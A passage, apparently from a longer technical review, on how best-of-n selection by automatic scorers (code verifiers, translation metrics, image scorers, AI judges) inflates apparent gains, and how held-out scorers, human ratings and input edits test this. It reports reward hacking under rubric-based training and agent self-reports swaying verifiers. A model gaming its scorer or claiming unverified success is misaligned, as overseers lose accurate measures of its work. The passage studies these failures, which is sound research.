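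Information about the evaluation tests can also reach the scorer without anyone running them. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, trained a language model to predict test results, so that agents could learn without a working copy of each project's software. They also used it to choose among eight patches per issue on SWE-bench Verified, predicting the result three times for each patch and selecting the patch with the best average. The share of issues resolved rose from 55.0% to 68.2%.

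Sun and colleagues report that the scorer's input includes the project's reference solution and the contents of the benchmark's tests, and that it is instructed to compare the agent's patch with that solution. The final evaluation ran those same tests, so the scorer had access to the answer when it predicted the result. An operator has no reference solution for a new issue, so the 13-point gain isn't a fair estimate of what selection would achieve there. Two earlier verifiers, which scored the agents' transcripts directly, reached 59.4% and 59.6% on patches from the same agent. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning through each test, but access to the answer could also explain it.

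Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an AI agent explore each project and write a weighted checklist for a good fix, without access to the evaluation tests, the reference solution or the project's history. A second model then graded 16 patches per issue against the checklist. It was given only the final patches, because an agent's commentary can sway a scorer.

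| Model writing the patches | Random pick | Best by AI-written tests | Best by checklist | Perfect pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 22.6% | 33.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% | 65.6% |

The checklist recovered 56% to 63% of the difference between a random and a perfect pick. Tests that an AI agent wrote for each issue recovered 36% to 38%. Since no scorer had access to the evaluation tests, these are real gains in passing them. But some wrong patches also pass those tests, so the figures don't exactly measure gains in correctness.

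The checklist sometimes marked down patches that passed the evaluation tests. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine these complaints on a sample of 100 issues, and it classed 54% as substantive, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% were redundant, too demanding or at odds with the task. A language model made this classification, so it is weaker evidence than the maintainers' reviews, but it also suggests that the tests miss real faults.

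### When two verifiers give the same gain

Even a clean gain at one value of n doesn't fully describe a verifier. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers that raised the share of issues resolved by 4.7 and 4.5 points. One was much better at separating successful from failed attempts, with an AUROC 0.095 higher, and its scores were about three times closer to the actual chance of success. When each verifier supplied the rewards for training an agent, the better-calibrated one produced steady improvement, while training with the other collapsed.

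Selection needs only one good patch at the top of each ranking, whereas training uses the scores of all the attempts. Two verifiers with equal gains at the same pool size, n, are therefore equally useful to an operator who only wants to select patches. But a gain at a small n is a poor guide to the gain at a larger n. Some verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples chose worse patches as the pool grew towards 32 attempts, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally improved. Shum and colleagues suggest that larger pools contain more attempts unlike anything in the training data, and one wrong patch scored above the correct ones is enough to leave the issue unsolved.

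Their AUROC covers all 16,000 attempts, 32 for each of the 500 issues, so a verifier can raise it partly by recognizing easy issues. For a different verifier on the same benchmark, Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 over all attempts and 0.75 among attempts at the same issue. A higher AUROC didn't always mean better selection. With patches from Qwen3-Coder-Max, the version of the verifier with the highest AUROC (0.755) chose a passing patch on 71.0% of issues, while another version with an AUROC of 0.742 did so on 71.8%, a difference of only four issues.

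With 32 attempts per issue, the finished verifier, also called SWE-RM, raised the share of issues where Qwen3-Coder-Max's chosen patch passes the benchmark's tests from 67.0% to 74.6%. Running the chosen patches and an equal number of random ones against stronger test suites would show how much of the 7.6-point gain is in correctness.

### Proof checkers

Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling disappears when a scorer never accepts a wrong answer, and a proof checker such as Lean comes very close to this. With f = 0, the ratio a/s is 1, and accuracy after n attempts is 1 − (1 − τp)^n, which approaches 100% as n grows if the model has some chance of writing a proof that the checker accepts. The same checker can safely be used for both choosing and evaluating, because every proof that passes is valid.

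The guarantee covers the statement as written in the checker's language, which may not be what the writer meant. Suppose a theorem is meant to hold for every natural number n, but its formal version mistakenly assumes that n is less than 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the formal theorem is trivially true and Lean correctly accepts a one-line proof. Generating more proofs can't reveal the mistake, because they all prove the same formal statement.

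A program can also be wrong even if it is proved to meet its specification. A specification for a sorting function might require only that the output be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a checker would accept a proof that it does. To rule out this function, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

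## Rescoring the chosen answers with a different automatic scorer

When there is no answer key or stricter test suite, researchers often have a different automatic scorer grade the chosen answers. For example, scorer A picks the best of n candidates, then scorers B, C and D grade A's picks and, for comparison, an ordinary answer to each question. If every scorer takes a turn choosing, the results form a matrix with a row for each choosing scorer and a column for each evaluating scorer.

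On the diagonal, each scorer grades the answers it chose, so its scores rise by construction. A gain that appears only there suggests that the chosen answers have more of something only that scorer rewards. Researchers usually interpret a gain in every column as a real improvement.

That reading assumes that the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose A and B each give an answer its true quality plus a normally distributed error, with the same variance for both, and let r be the correlation between their errors. When A chooses,

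gain in B's score = true gain × (1 + r × Var(error) / Var(quality)).

If r is zero, B's gain equals the true gain on average, however noisy B is. In the earlier example where quality and error vary equally, the best of 100 candidates gained 3.5 points in score and 1.8 in quality. B's gain would be 1.8 points with an r of zero, but 2.7 with an r of 0.5. The overstatement grows as the candidates become more alike in quality. With r still at 0.5, B's gain would be three times the true gain if the standard deviation of quality were half as large. If all candidates were equally good, B's whole gain would come from shared error.

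We can't determine r from the scores alone, because two scorers agree both when they are accurate and when they make the same errors. Measuring r requires human ratings, which translation researchers have collected for this kind of selection.

### Choosing a translation by a metric

Translation metrics are programs that grade translations, and most of the recent ones are neural networks trained on human ratings. A reference-free metric, also called a quality estimation metric, uses only the source text and the translation. Reranking candidate translations by such a metric is ordinary best-of-n selection.

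A reference-based metric compares a translation with a human translation, which a new text doesn't have. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the model's own candidates in place of the human translation. It compares each candidate with all the candidates and returns the one with the highest average score. With 128 candidates, that takes 128 × 128 = 16,384 comparisons per sentence. Like the selection rule of Jinnai and colleagues, MBR favours typical candidates.

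Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) filled in the matrix for both methods in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro generate 128 translations of each sentence in 14 language pairs, then used a range of metrics both to choose translations and to evaluate the choices. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most likely next token each time. The table shows part of the matrix, averaged over all language pairs. Lower is better for MetricX, which counts errors, and higher is better for the other metrics. The last metric, chrF, counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the human one.

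| Translation chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

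The best score in each column is on the diagonal, as expected, but much of the gain carries over to other neural metrics. Choosing by XCOMET-XXL raises the XCOMET-XXL score by 7.6 points, and choosing by MetricX, which has a different design, still raises it by 3.2. Someone who chose by MetricX and evaluated with XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL would report an improvement on both. Statistical tests would support that report, since nearly all these differences are significant at the 0.1% level. However, the tests only rule out luck in the choice of test sentences and don't detect errors that the metrics share.

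### What people thought of the same translations

Kovacs and colleagues then had people rate translations of 400 source segments in each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Hausa, Swahili and Malayalam, and Chinese into English. A rater marked every error in a translation, and the weighted errors added up to a score from 0 (best) to 25. The same rater scored all the translations of a given segment, so differences in strictness between raters could not favour one method over another.

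Choosing translations by a single metric generally gave no improvement over greedy decoding. In four cases the chosen translations were significantly worse: with MetricX for Chinese to English, with two metrics for Malayalam, and with one for Swahili. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL had given those translations significantly better scores than the greedy ones.

The damage was mostly to accuracy. In Chinese user reviews, for instance, choosing by MetricX cut fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 per segment but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one Chinese sentence, a seller tells a customer who asked about an order that it hasn't shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. In the translation that MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both ranked first, the seller says the item is out of stock. The rater gave this translation ten points for accuracy errors, equal to two major mistakes, while XCOMET-XXL gave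 it a perfect 1.000. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 both scored it below the greedy translation, so two of the held-out scorers would have flagged the error in this case.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MetricX makes such mistakes in MBR decoding because it doesn't use the source sentence. If many candidates contain the same fluent but made-up content, each raises the others' scores.

Combining metrics worked better. Each metric ranked the 128 candidates from 0 for the best to 127 for the worst, and the candidate with the lowest average rank won. If one of five metrics ranks a candidate 0 and the other four rank it 60, its average is 48, so it loses to a candidate that all five rank 10. The method with the best human ratings averaged the ranks of all the metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including simple ones such as chrF. It was significantly better than greedy decoding overall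 and had the best ratings in every language pair except English–Hindi.

No single column of the matrix would have picked out this method, because each metric gave its highest score to the answers chosen with it. There was a hint in the held-out columns, where a similar average without the simple metrics scored higher on the XCOMET and CometKiwi families than any single metric from outside those families did. This test was not fully independent, because the average included COMET22, which is related to both families. The neural metrics therefore correctly ranked averaging above choosing by one metric, but incorrectly ranked choosing by one metric above not choosing at all.

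Only one person rated each translation, and all the translations came from one model. The raters never saw the translations chosen by some metrics, including BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues checked how well those metrics' scores matched the ratings they had, and concluded that switching to another single metric would probably not have helped much.

### Why earlier studies found gains

Three years earlier, MBR decoding had done well with human raters. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 candidates per sentence from a much smaller translation model and chose among them using BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings. Professional translators then marked the errors. For English into German, beam search, the usual way of finding a highly probable translation, had an error score of 2.03. MBR decoding lowered it to 1.57 or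 1.66, depending on the version of BLEURT, and both improvements were significant. For German into English, the scores were already low and the improvements were small.

Kovacs and colleagues think that better translation models explain the difference. Choosing by a metric used to improve translations by making them more fluent, but Gemini's were already fluent. In their study, greedy translations got better ratings than the human references in all six language pairs. This explanation fits the formula above. When the candidates differ little in quality, the metric's errors determine more of the choices, and errors shared with other metrics make up more of the apparent gain. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the two studies also used different metrics, languages and raters.

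A poor translation model is also a problem. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model a quarter of the size, choosing by BLEURT raised the BLEURT score slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but lowered the translators' rating from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. The smaller model's candidates were poor substitutes for a human translation, so resembling them did not indicate quality.

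Reranking by a single reference-free metric failed even in these early studies. Freitag and colleagues found that it sometimes returned translations unrelated to the source sentence. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) tested this kind of reranking on four sets of texts, using COMET-QE to choose the translations. The table shows each score under beam search and then under reranking.

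| Texts | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | People's rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 0.580 → 0.601 | 0.738 → 0.746 | 36.0 → 29.8 | 4.28 → 4.19 |
| English–Russian news | 0.536 → 0.621 | 0.695 → 0.713 | 23.9 → 20.3 | 3.62 → 3.25 |
| English–German talks | 0.303 → 0.407 | 0.664 → 0.685 | 29.1 → 27.4 | 3.68 → 3.67 |
| English–French talks | 0.481 → 0.555 | 0.653 → 0.663 | 38.1 → 35.6 | 3.92 → 3.63 |

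COMET is closely related to COMET-QE, so its rise is weak evidence that the answers improved. BLEURT, which is not closely related to COMET-QE, also rose on all four sets, but human ratings fell on all four (by a negligible amount on one).

BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, fell along with the ratings. It also fell in the 2021 study, from 34.3 to 29.2, when the translators found a clear improvement, so its agreement with the ratings here doesn't establish that the older metric is more reliable. Metrics of this kind give higher scores to the most common wording, and their scores drop whenever selection moves away from it, whether the new wording is better or worse. A matrix in which the neural metrics rise and the word-counting metrics fall therefore doesn't show whether the translations improved.

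The 2022 study also tested two methods that use several metrics, and both got higher average ratings than beam search on all four sets. The more elaborate one ranked the candidates by a weighted mix of reference-free metrics, then applied MBR with COMET to the best of them. Its improvement was significant on three sets. MBR with COMET alone gave significant improvements for the two smaller models and made little difference for the two larger ones.

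### A held-out evaluation that failed in public

WMT, the main annual contest in machine translation, provided a test of this design in 2024. One entry, Tower-v2, chose its translations by MBR with COMET. The organizers' preliminary ranking used two other metrics, MetricX-XL and CometKiwi-XL, and put Tower-v2 first in all 11 language pairs. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human ratings did not put it first in all 11.

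Pombal and colleagues measured how often different metrics ranked Tower-v2 and its rivals in the same order as people did. The measure also accounts for the confidence of each ranking, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. Against the strongest rivals, where the bias matters most, COMET scored 0.678, even though Tower-v2 had used it to choose its answers. The neural metrics that had not been used to choose the answers scored 0.648 to 0.652, so switching to a held-out metric did not improve agreement with people.

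Pombal and colleagues propose a correction instead. They train a statistical model to predict the COMET score from several other metrics' scores, using translations from systems that did not use COMET. When the organizers evaluate a system that did use COMET, they replace its real COMET score with the predicted one. If selection has inflated COMET more than the other metrics, the predicted score will be lower than the real one. In comparisons with strong rivals, the correction raised agreement with human orderings to 0.685. The gain is small, presumably because selection has inflated the other metrics too. Across all rivals, a version trained on more systems and restricted to reference-based metrics reached 0.866, compared with 0.828 for COMET, but Pombal and colleagues identified it by trying many versions on the same contest data.

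They also looked at single sentences, in English-to-Chinese experiments with 20 candidates each. After selection by COMET, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on about 63% of sentences. Much of the disagreement came from the remaining third or so, where COMET rose and chrF fell. Those are the sentences to send to a human reader first, although a disagreement does not show which metric is right.

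General-purpose AI judges showed the same pattern as specialized metrics. When Prometheus 2, an open judge model, chose among Chinese–English translations, the average grade it gave the chosen translations rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

### Attractive images and faithful images

Image generators produce different results from different random starting points, so best-of-n also works for them. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, chose among 96 images per prompt from FLUX.1-dev. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, chose among 390 from a smaller model, Infinity-2B. Both teams used the same 200 prompts and scorers. The aesthetic score predicts how attractive people would find an image, regardless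 of the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the text. ImageReward predicts people's overall preferences. Ma and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Flash grade the images from 0 to 100 on five aspects of quality.

| Image chosen by | FLUX: aesthetic | FLUX: text match | FLUX: Gemini's grade | Infinity: aesthetic | Infinity: text match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 84.3 | 6.06 | 0.71 |
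| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 86.0 | 7.19 | 0.67 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 86.2 | 5.83 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 87.1 | 6.11 | 0.72 |
| Average rank of all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 88.2 | 6.53 | 0.75 |

Selection by the aesthetic score made images more attractive but less faithful to the prompt, and selection by CLIPScore did the reverse. Both papers call this "verifier hacking". The term fits only loosely, because the aesthetic score may measure attractiveness accurately, but attractiveness is only part of what the user wants. The held-out scores are informative here because the scorers measure different things, so they are less likely to share errors than two translation metrics trained for the same purpose.

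Gemini's grade rose in every case, and it rose most with the average rank. Ma and colleagues treat this grade as a substitute for human preferences, but the translation results are a reason to be cautious about a gain of two to four points from one AI grader.

Averaging scores also helps only if every score is relevant to the task. On a second benchmark, which tests whether images have the right colours, shapes and numbers of objects, Ma and colleagues found that ImageReward alone beat the average in all six categories. They blame the aesthetic score, which makes up a third of the average and made most results worse when used alone.

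A scorer that grades one image at a time cannot detect some losses. In experiments with a simpler generator, Ma and colleagues chose the images that a classifier most confidently assigned to the requested category. The images became more recognizable but more alike, and only a measure computed over the whole set revealed the loss of variety.

### Why scorers make the same mistakes

The most obvious reason different scorers make the same errors is that they share training data. Pombal and colleagues note that most neural translation metrics learn from similar human ratings and have similar architectures. If the raters tended to score fluent mistranslations too highly, every metric trained on their ratings would learn to do the same. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar effect from shared pretraining in their reward models.

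Another possible cause is self-preference. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which AI judges gave higher marks to text from their own model family. In best-of-n, all the candidates come from the same model, so a fixed bonus for that model's writing raises every score equally and is as harmless as the constant error in Wahi's example. The bonus also cancels when a held-out judge compares the chosen answers with random ones from the same pool, but not when it compares them with another model's answers, as on a leaderboard.

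A more damaging form of self-preference varies from candidate to candidate. A model that finds a certain faulty argument convincing is likely both to write it and to approve it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested for this with models from several families on nine sets of problems with checkable answers. The models solved the problems and then judged solutions, each as right or wrong, from themselves, from relatives in the same family, and from other families. Lu and colleagues define a verifier's gain as

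gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct.

The first share limits accuracy just as it does for test suites, so the gain is the most that repeated attempts can add. On average, the gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions, slightly larger when they judged those of other models in their family, and largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong solutions written by themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

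Some of this difference may come from the solver's strength rather than its family. When a strong model judges itself, the solver is also strong, so there is less room for improvement and the remaining errors are harder to spot. Solutions from other families come from both weak and strong solvers. Lu and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't involve bias. Phrases that suggest checking appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the two older families, so a second check by the same model may find little that the first one missed.

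A more direct test measured how similar two models' solutions were in meaning. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, the verifier accepted more wrong solutions when its own solutions resembled the solver's, and the gain from verification was smaller. Similarity might again partly reflect strength, because strong models resemble each other in being right. Still, choosing a verifier from a different family does not guarantee that it is independent of the solver. Comparing the two models' own answers to a few hundred questions is an easy way to check whether they are too similar.

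The value of self-checking also depends on the questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares a model's verdict on its own answer with a simpler signal, the total log-probability the model assigns to that answer. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the verdict was better at separating right from wrong answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (AUROC 0.886 versus 0.753). On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the log-probability was clearly better. A model that has learned a misconception will presumably also approve it when checking its own answer. The paper studies when to trust an answer, so its results apply only indirectly to choosing among several answers to one question.

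### Having a panel recheck the credits

A panel of judges from different model families should share fewer errors with the original scorer than any single judge from the scorer's own family would. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used such a panel to measure how much of a gain is false. The same measure could be used for best-of-n, but the paper's numbers do not carry over because they come from training, in which a model changes its answers to earn more reward.

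The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered medical and science questions. For each question there was a rubric, a weighted list of things that a good answer should contain, and an AI verifier credited the items it found. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the newly credited items, which the verifier accepted now but had not accepted at the previous check. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the same items. The exploitation rate is

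(weight of newly credited items that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited items).

With a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a much more accurate verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The verifier's own score rose in all these runs, but with the weak verifier the panel's score soon levelled off.

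A verifier that scores an item inconsistently will sometimes credit it by chance when the answer doesn't contain it, and these errors count as new credits. A rate above zero therefore doesn't prove exploitation by itself, and the rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence than either number alone. The measure can also understate exploitation, because it misses any false credit that even one panel member accepts. To use it for best-of-n, an operator could take the items that the scorer credits in the chosen answer but not in a random candidate, and compare the panel's rejection rate for those items at small and large n.

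The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes. The weak one gave about seven times as many false credits, but for both verifiers roughly a third of these went to answers that met only part of a requirement, a third to points the answer never stated, and the rest to answers that were merely on the right topic. The panel may share some of these weaknesses. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, which still leaves many disagreements.

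Judges from different families can also share an error because they share instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare a model's answers to medical questions from before and after it was trained with the accurate verifier. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

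## Changing what the scorer sees

An experimenter can also test a scorer without a second one, by changing its input. The experimenter keeps the same candidates, removes or rewrites one part of what the scorer reads, and checks whether the scorer chooses different candidates and whether those are correct as often as before. Coverage and the accuracy of a random pick cannot change, because they depend only on the candidates. Any difference in the accuracy of the chosen answers must come from the scorer's ranking.

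A scorer that tracks correctness should choose worse answers when it loses information that bears on correctness, and its scores should fall when someone inserts an error. Its scores should not change when only the wording, length or layout changes. Testing a scorer requires both inserted errors and style edits, because a scorer that gives every answer a 5 passes all the style tests, and one that marks down any edited text passes all the tests with inserted errors.

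### Hiding the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that hiding the question from a reward model barely changed how well it chose among solutions. They used four sets of mathematics problems and a reward model of 1.5 billion parameters, which scored solutions from a larger model. A single solution was correct 64.4% of the time on average, and the one it scored highest out of 16 was correct 66.5% of the time. Without the question, accuracy fell only to 66.1%. Cutting the first half of each solution instead lowered it to 65.5%.

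Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. But their result could also arise without this flaw. A solution usually repeats the numbers and conditions it uses, so it contains much of the question's information. All the candidates also attempt the same question, so the scorer rarely has to reject a sound solution to a different problem. Finally, selection gained only 2.1 points to begin with, which left little gain to lose.

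The reward model did use the question when it had one. Changing the numbers in the question altered the scores much more than deleting the question did.

Gui and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment, and one of their four reward models gave a more worrying result. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems, and the reward models scored them with and without the question. For three of the models, accuracy showed no statistically supported decline as n grew, even without the question. For the fourth, Tulu-3 8B, accuracy peaked at n = 64 with the question and at n = 4 without it. Without the question, accuracy had dropped by 6 points by n = 256.

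Deleting the question also changed the form of the conversation, so the result doesn't by itself show that this reward model can't recognize good answers without the question. Reward models normally score a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant answers it. In the answer-only version, the answer was the only message, and it appeared as the user's. Gui and colleagues therefore tried two more versions that kept the usual form. One replaced the question with the text "[Question omitted]", and the other put each answer under a question from a different problem.

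| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Rank accuracy | Accuracy of the top-scored 1%, compared with all answers | Best n | Drop from the best n to n = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points (3.2 to 8.8) |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points (−0.7 to 2.3) |
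| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points (−1.4 to 3.4) |

Masking the question hides it as completely as deleting it, but masking did not produce the large drop. Missing information therefore cannot explain the drop by itself, and the answer's unusual place in the conversation is a more likely cause. Confirming this would require putting both the question and the answer in the user's message, which Gui and colleagues did not try. The drop may occur only when the question is missing and the answer is in an unusual place.

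Giving the model a wrong question lowered rank accuracy more than masking the question did. The effect was larger for another reward model, Skywork Qwen3-4B, whose rank accuracy was 81.2% with the right question, 79.2% with the question masked and 63.9% with a wrong one. Both models' scores clearly depend on the question, which an experimenter who only masked it could easily have missed.

When Tulu-3 8B saw only answers, the ones it put in its top 1% were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations, and were less likely to present a final answer in a box. The grading program checked for that box, so it may have marked some of them wrong because of their format rather than their mathematics. On 1,319 grade-school problems, the answer-only version caused no supported decline for any of the four models.

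### The record behind a patch

A coding agent leaves a long record of its written thoughts, the commands it ran and their output, and the final patch. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of this record a verifier needs. Their agent made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to predict from the issue, the record and the patch whether an attempt had succeeded. They also trained versions on only part of that input.

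The verifier's choices resolved 42.8% of the issues when it saw the full record and 37.6% when it saw only the patch. Another version, apparently trained on the record without the agent's thoughts, reached 41.4%. A single attempt resolved 34.4%, and coverage was 64.4%.

Only the patch determines whether an issue is fixed, so Jain and colleagues take the fall from 42.8% to 37.6% as a sign that the verifier relies heavily on other things, such as the agent's commentary, which can mislead it. They also examined a case where the verifier accepted a failed fix for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. The verifier's attention, a rough guide to which text influenced its verdict, was highest on two statements by the agent: that the fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases.

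But the record also contains real evidence. Agents often run a script that reproduces the bug, and its output shows whether the bug still occurs after the patch. A verifier that reads only the patch has to work that out from the code. If this output is what helps, a fall of 5 points is what we would expect when a good verifier loses relevant information. In the SymPy case, the passages that received the most attention also included output from the agent's own script, which reported success.

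If the 41.4% does belong to the record without thoughts, it supports this second reading. Removing the thoughts would then have lowered the result by only 1.4 points, or seven issues out of 500, and removing the rest of the record would have lowered it by another 3.8. The full record also led to better choices on average, so any harm from misleading commentary must have been smaller than the benefit of everything else in the record. The scorer could still be biased towards confident agents, and that bias could decide individual cases.

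Rewriting the commentary would be a better test than removing it. One could keep the patch, the commands and their output unchanged, but make confident remarks sound doubtful and doubtful ones sound confident, then see whether the verifier's choices change. This would also show whether Raghavendra and colleagues were right to give their graders only the final patches.

Training a new verifier for each kind of input avoids the problem with Tulu-3 8B, because every verifier receives input in the form it was trained on. However, this method measures how much a verifier can learn from the remaining information, not how much the original verifier relied on what was removed. A verifier with access to the full record might follow the agent's commentary even when it could have learned the same thing from the patch.

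Running the code gives evidence that the agent's commentary can't influence. Jain and colleagues trained a second agent to write tests for each issue. They took the patches that did best on the project's existing tests and ranked them by how many of the new tests they passed. This method resolved 43.7% of the issues, hardly more than the verifier did. On most issues, fewer than a fifth of the new tests distinguished the best correct patch from the best incorrect one. There were also a few tests that an incorrect patch passed and a correct one failed, and on some issues these made up as many as 10% of the tests.

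A combination of the two methods did much better. It kept only the patches that the verifier rated highest, ranked those by the tests, and used the verifier's score to break ties. This resolved 51.0% of the issues, achieving 55% of the improvement that a perfect pick would give over a single attempt. The verifier alone achieved 28% of that improvement, and the tests alone achieved 31%. Evidently the two methods make different mistakes. The combination still left a selection gap of about 13 points.

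### Same content, different style

The wrong answers that score highest can suggest which features of style to test. Gui and colleagues looked at short Python tasks on which six reward models did badly at the top of their rankings. Wrong programs in the top eighth of scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and 13 percentage points more likely to come with explanatory text outside the code. This is only a correlation, since longer programs may differ in many other ways. To find out whether length itself raises the score, one has to lengthen a program without changing what it does, then score it again. Benchmarks such as RM-Bench (2024) test how reward models handle style and subtle errors.

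In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five AI judges on matched pairs of answers. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Soumik measured length bias as the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. In another set of pairs, one answer was in plain prose and the other presented the same content in markdown, with headings, lists and bold type.

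| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

So the direction of length bias differs between model families, and a correction that suits one judge may make another worse. The evidence that Claude prefers short answers is weak, though, because −0.12 is a margin of only six pairs out of 50. An earlier version of the analysis also distorted the results by counting how often a judge chose the answer shown first, which was the longer one in only 34 of the 50 pairs.

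Longer answers are sometimes better, so Soumik added a control of 25 pairs, each with a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So whether or not a judge favored padding, it usually chose the longer answer when the extra length was useful.

Markdown might also make an answer easier to read, in which case preferring it would not be a bias. Two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. The sample is small, but the gap between the people and most of the judges is large.

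Some verdicts change only because a judge is inconsistent. To allow for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the number of verdicts that changed on repetition from the number that changed after an edit. In October 2026 they tested seven ordinary AI judges, five of them 2026 models, and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

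Their tests show that it matters which answer one edits. When they added invented citations to the worse of two answers, the accuracy of a typical decision model rose from 66% to 81%. When they added them to the better answer, it fell to 41%. The models were marking down whichever answer had the citation. A test with citations only on worse answers would have mistaken this bias for good judgment. (Since the citations were fake, and some were implausible, marking them down may not be entirely wrong.)

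Padding had a similar effect on the ordinary judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, favoured padded answers, but all five 2026 models marked them down. Padding would therefore make the newer judges look more accurate if the padded answer was wrong and less accurate if it was right.

Changing the emotional tone had the most dramatic effect. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced the better answer with versions rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Accuracy here means choosing the clearer, more coherent answer, since both answers in each pair reached the right result. An angry rewrite may in fact be less clear than the original. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, as one would expect if some had damaged the answer. Lukassen and colleagues didn't have people compare the rewrites with the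 originals, which would be needed to settle this.

They added a note to the prompt saying that one of the answers came from, for example, a refugee or a woman. For a typical decision model, this changed about 3% of verdicts beyond chance. A control note saying that the answer came from a software engineer changed about 4%, so the effect came from adding a note at all, not from the group it named.

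Judges that reason before giving a verdict seem less sensitive to style. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had another model pad the worse answer in each pair. The small judge Qwen3-4B scored 83.5% for consistency when it reasoned first and 73.9% when it didn't. In Soumik's tests, asking for step-by-step analysis reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, which is still a strong preference.

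### Fluent solutions with broken reasoning

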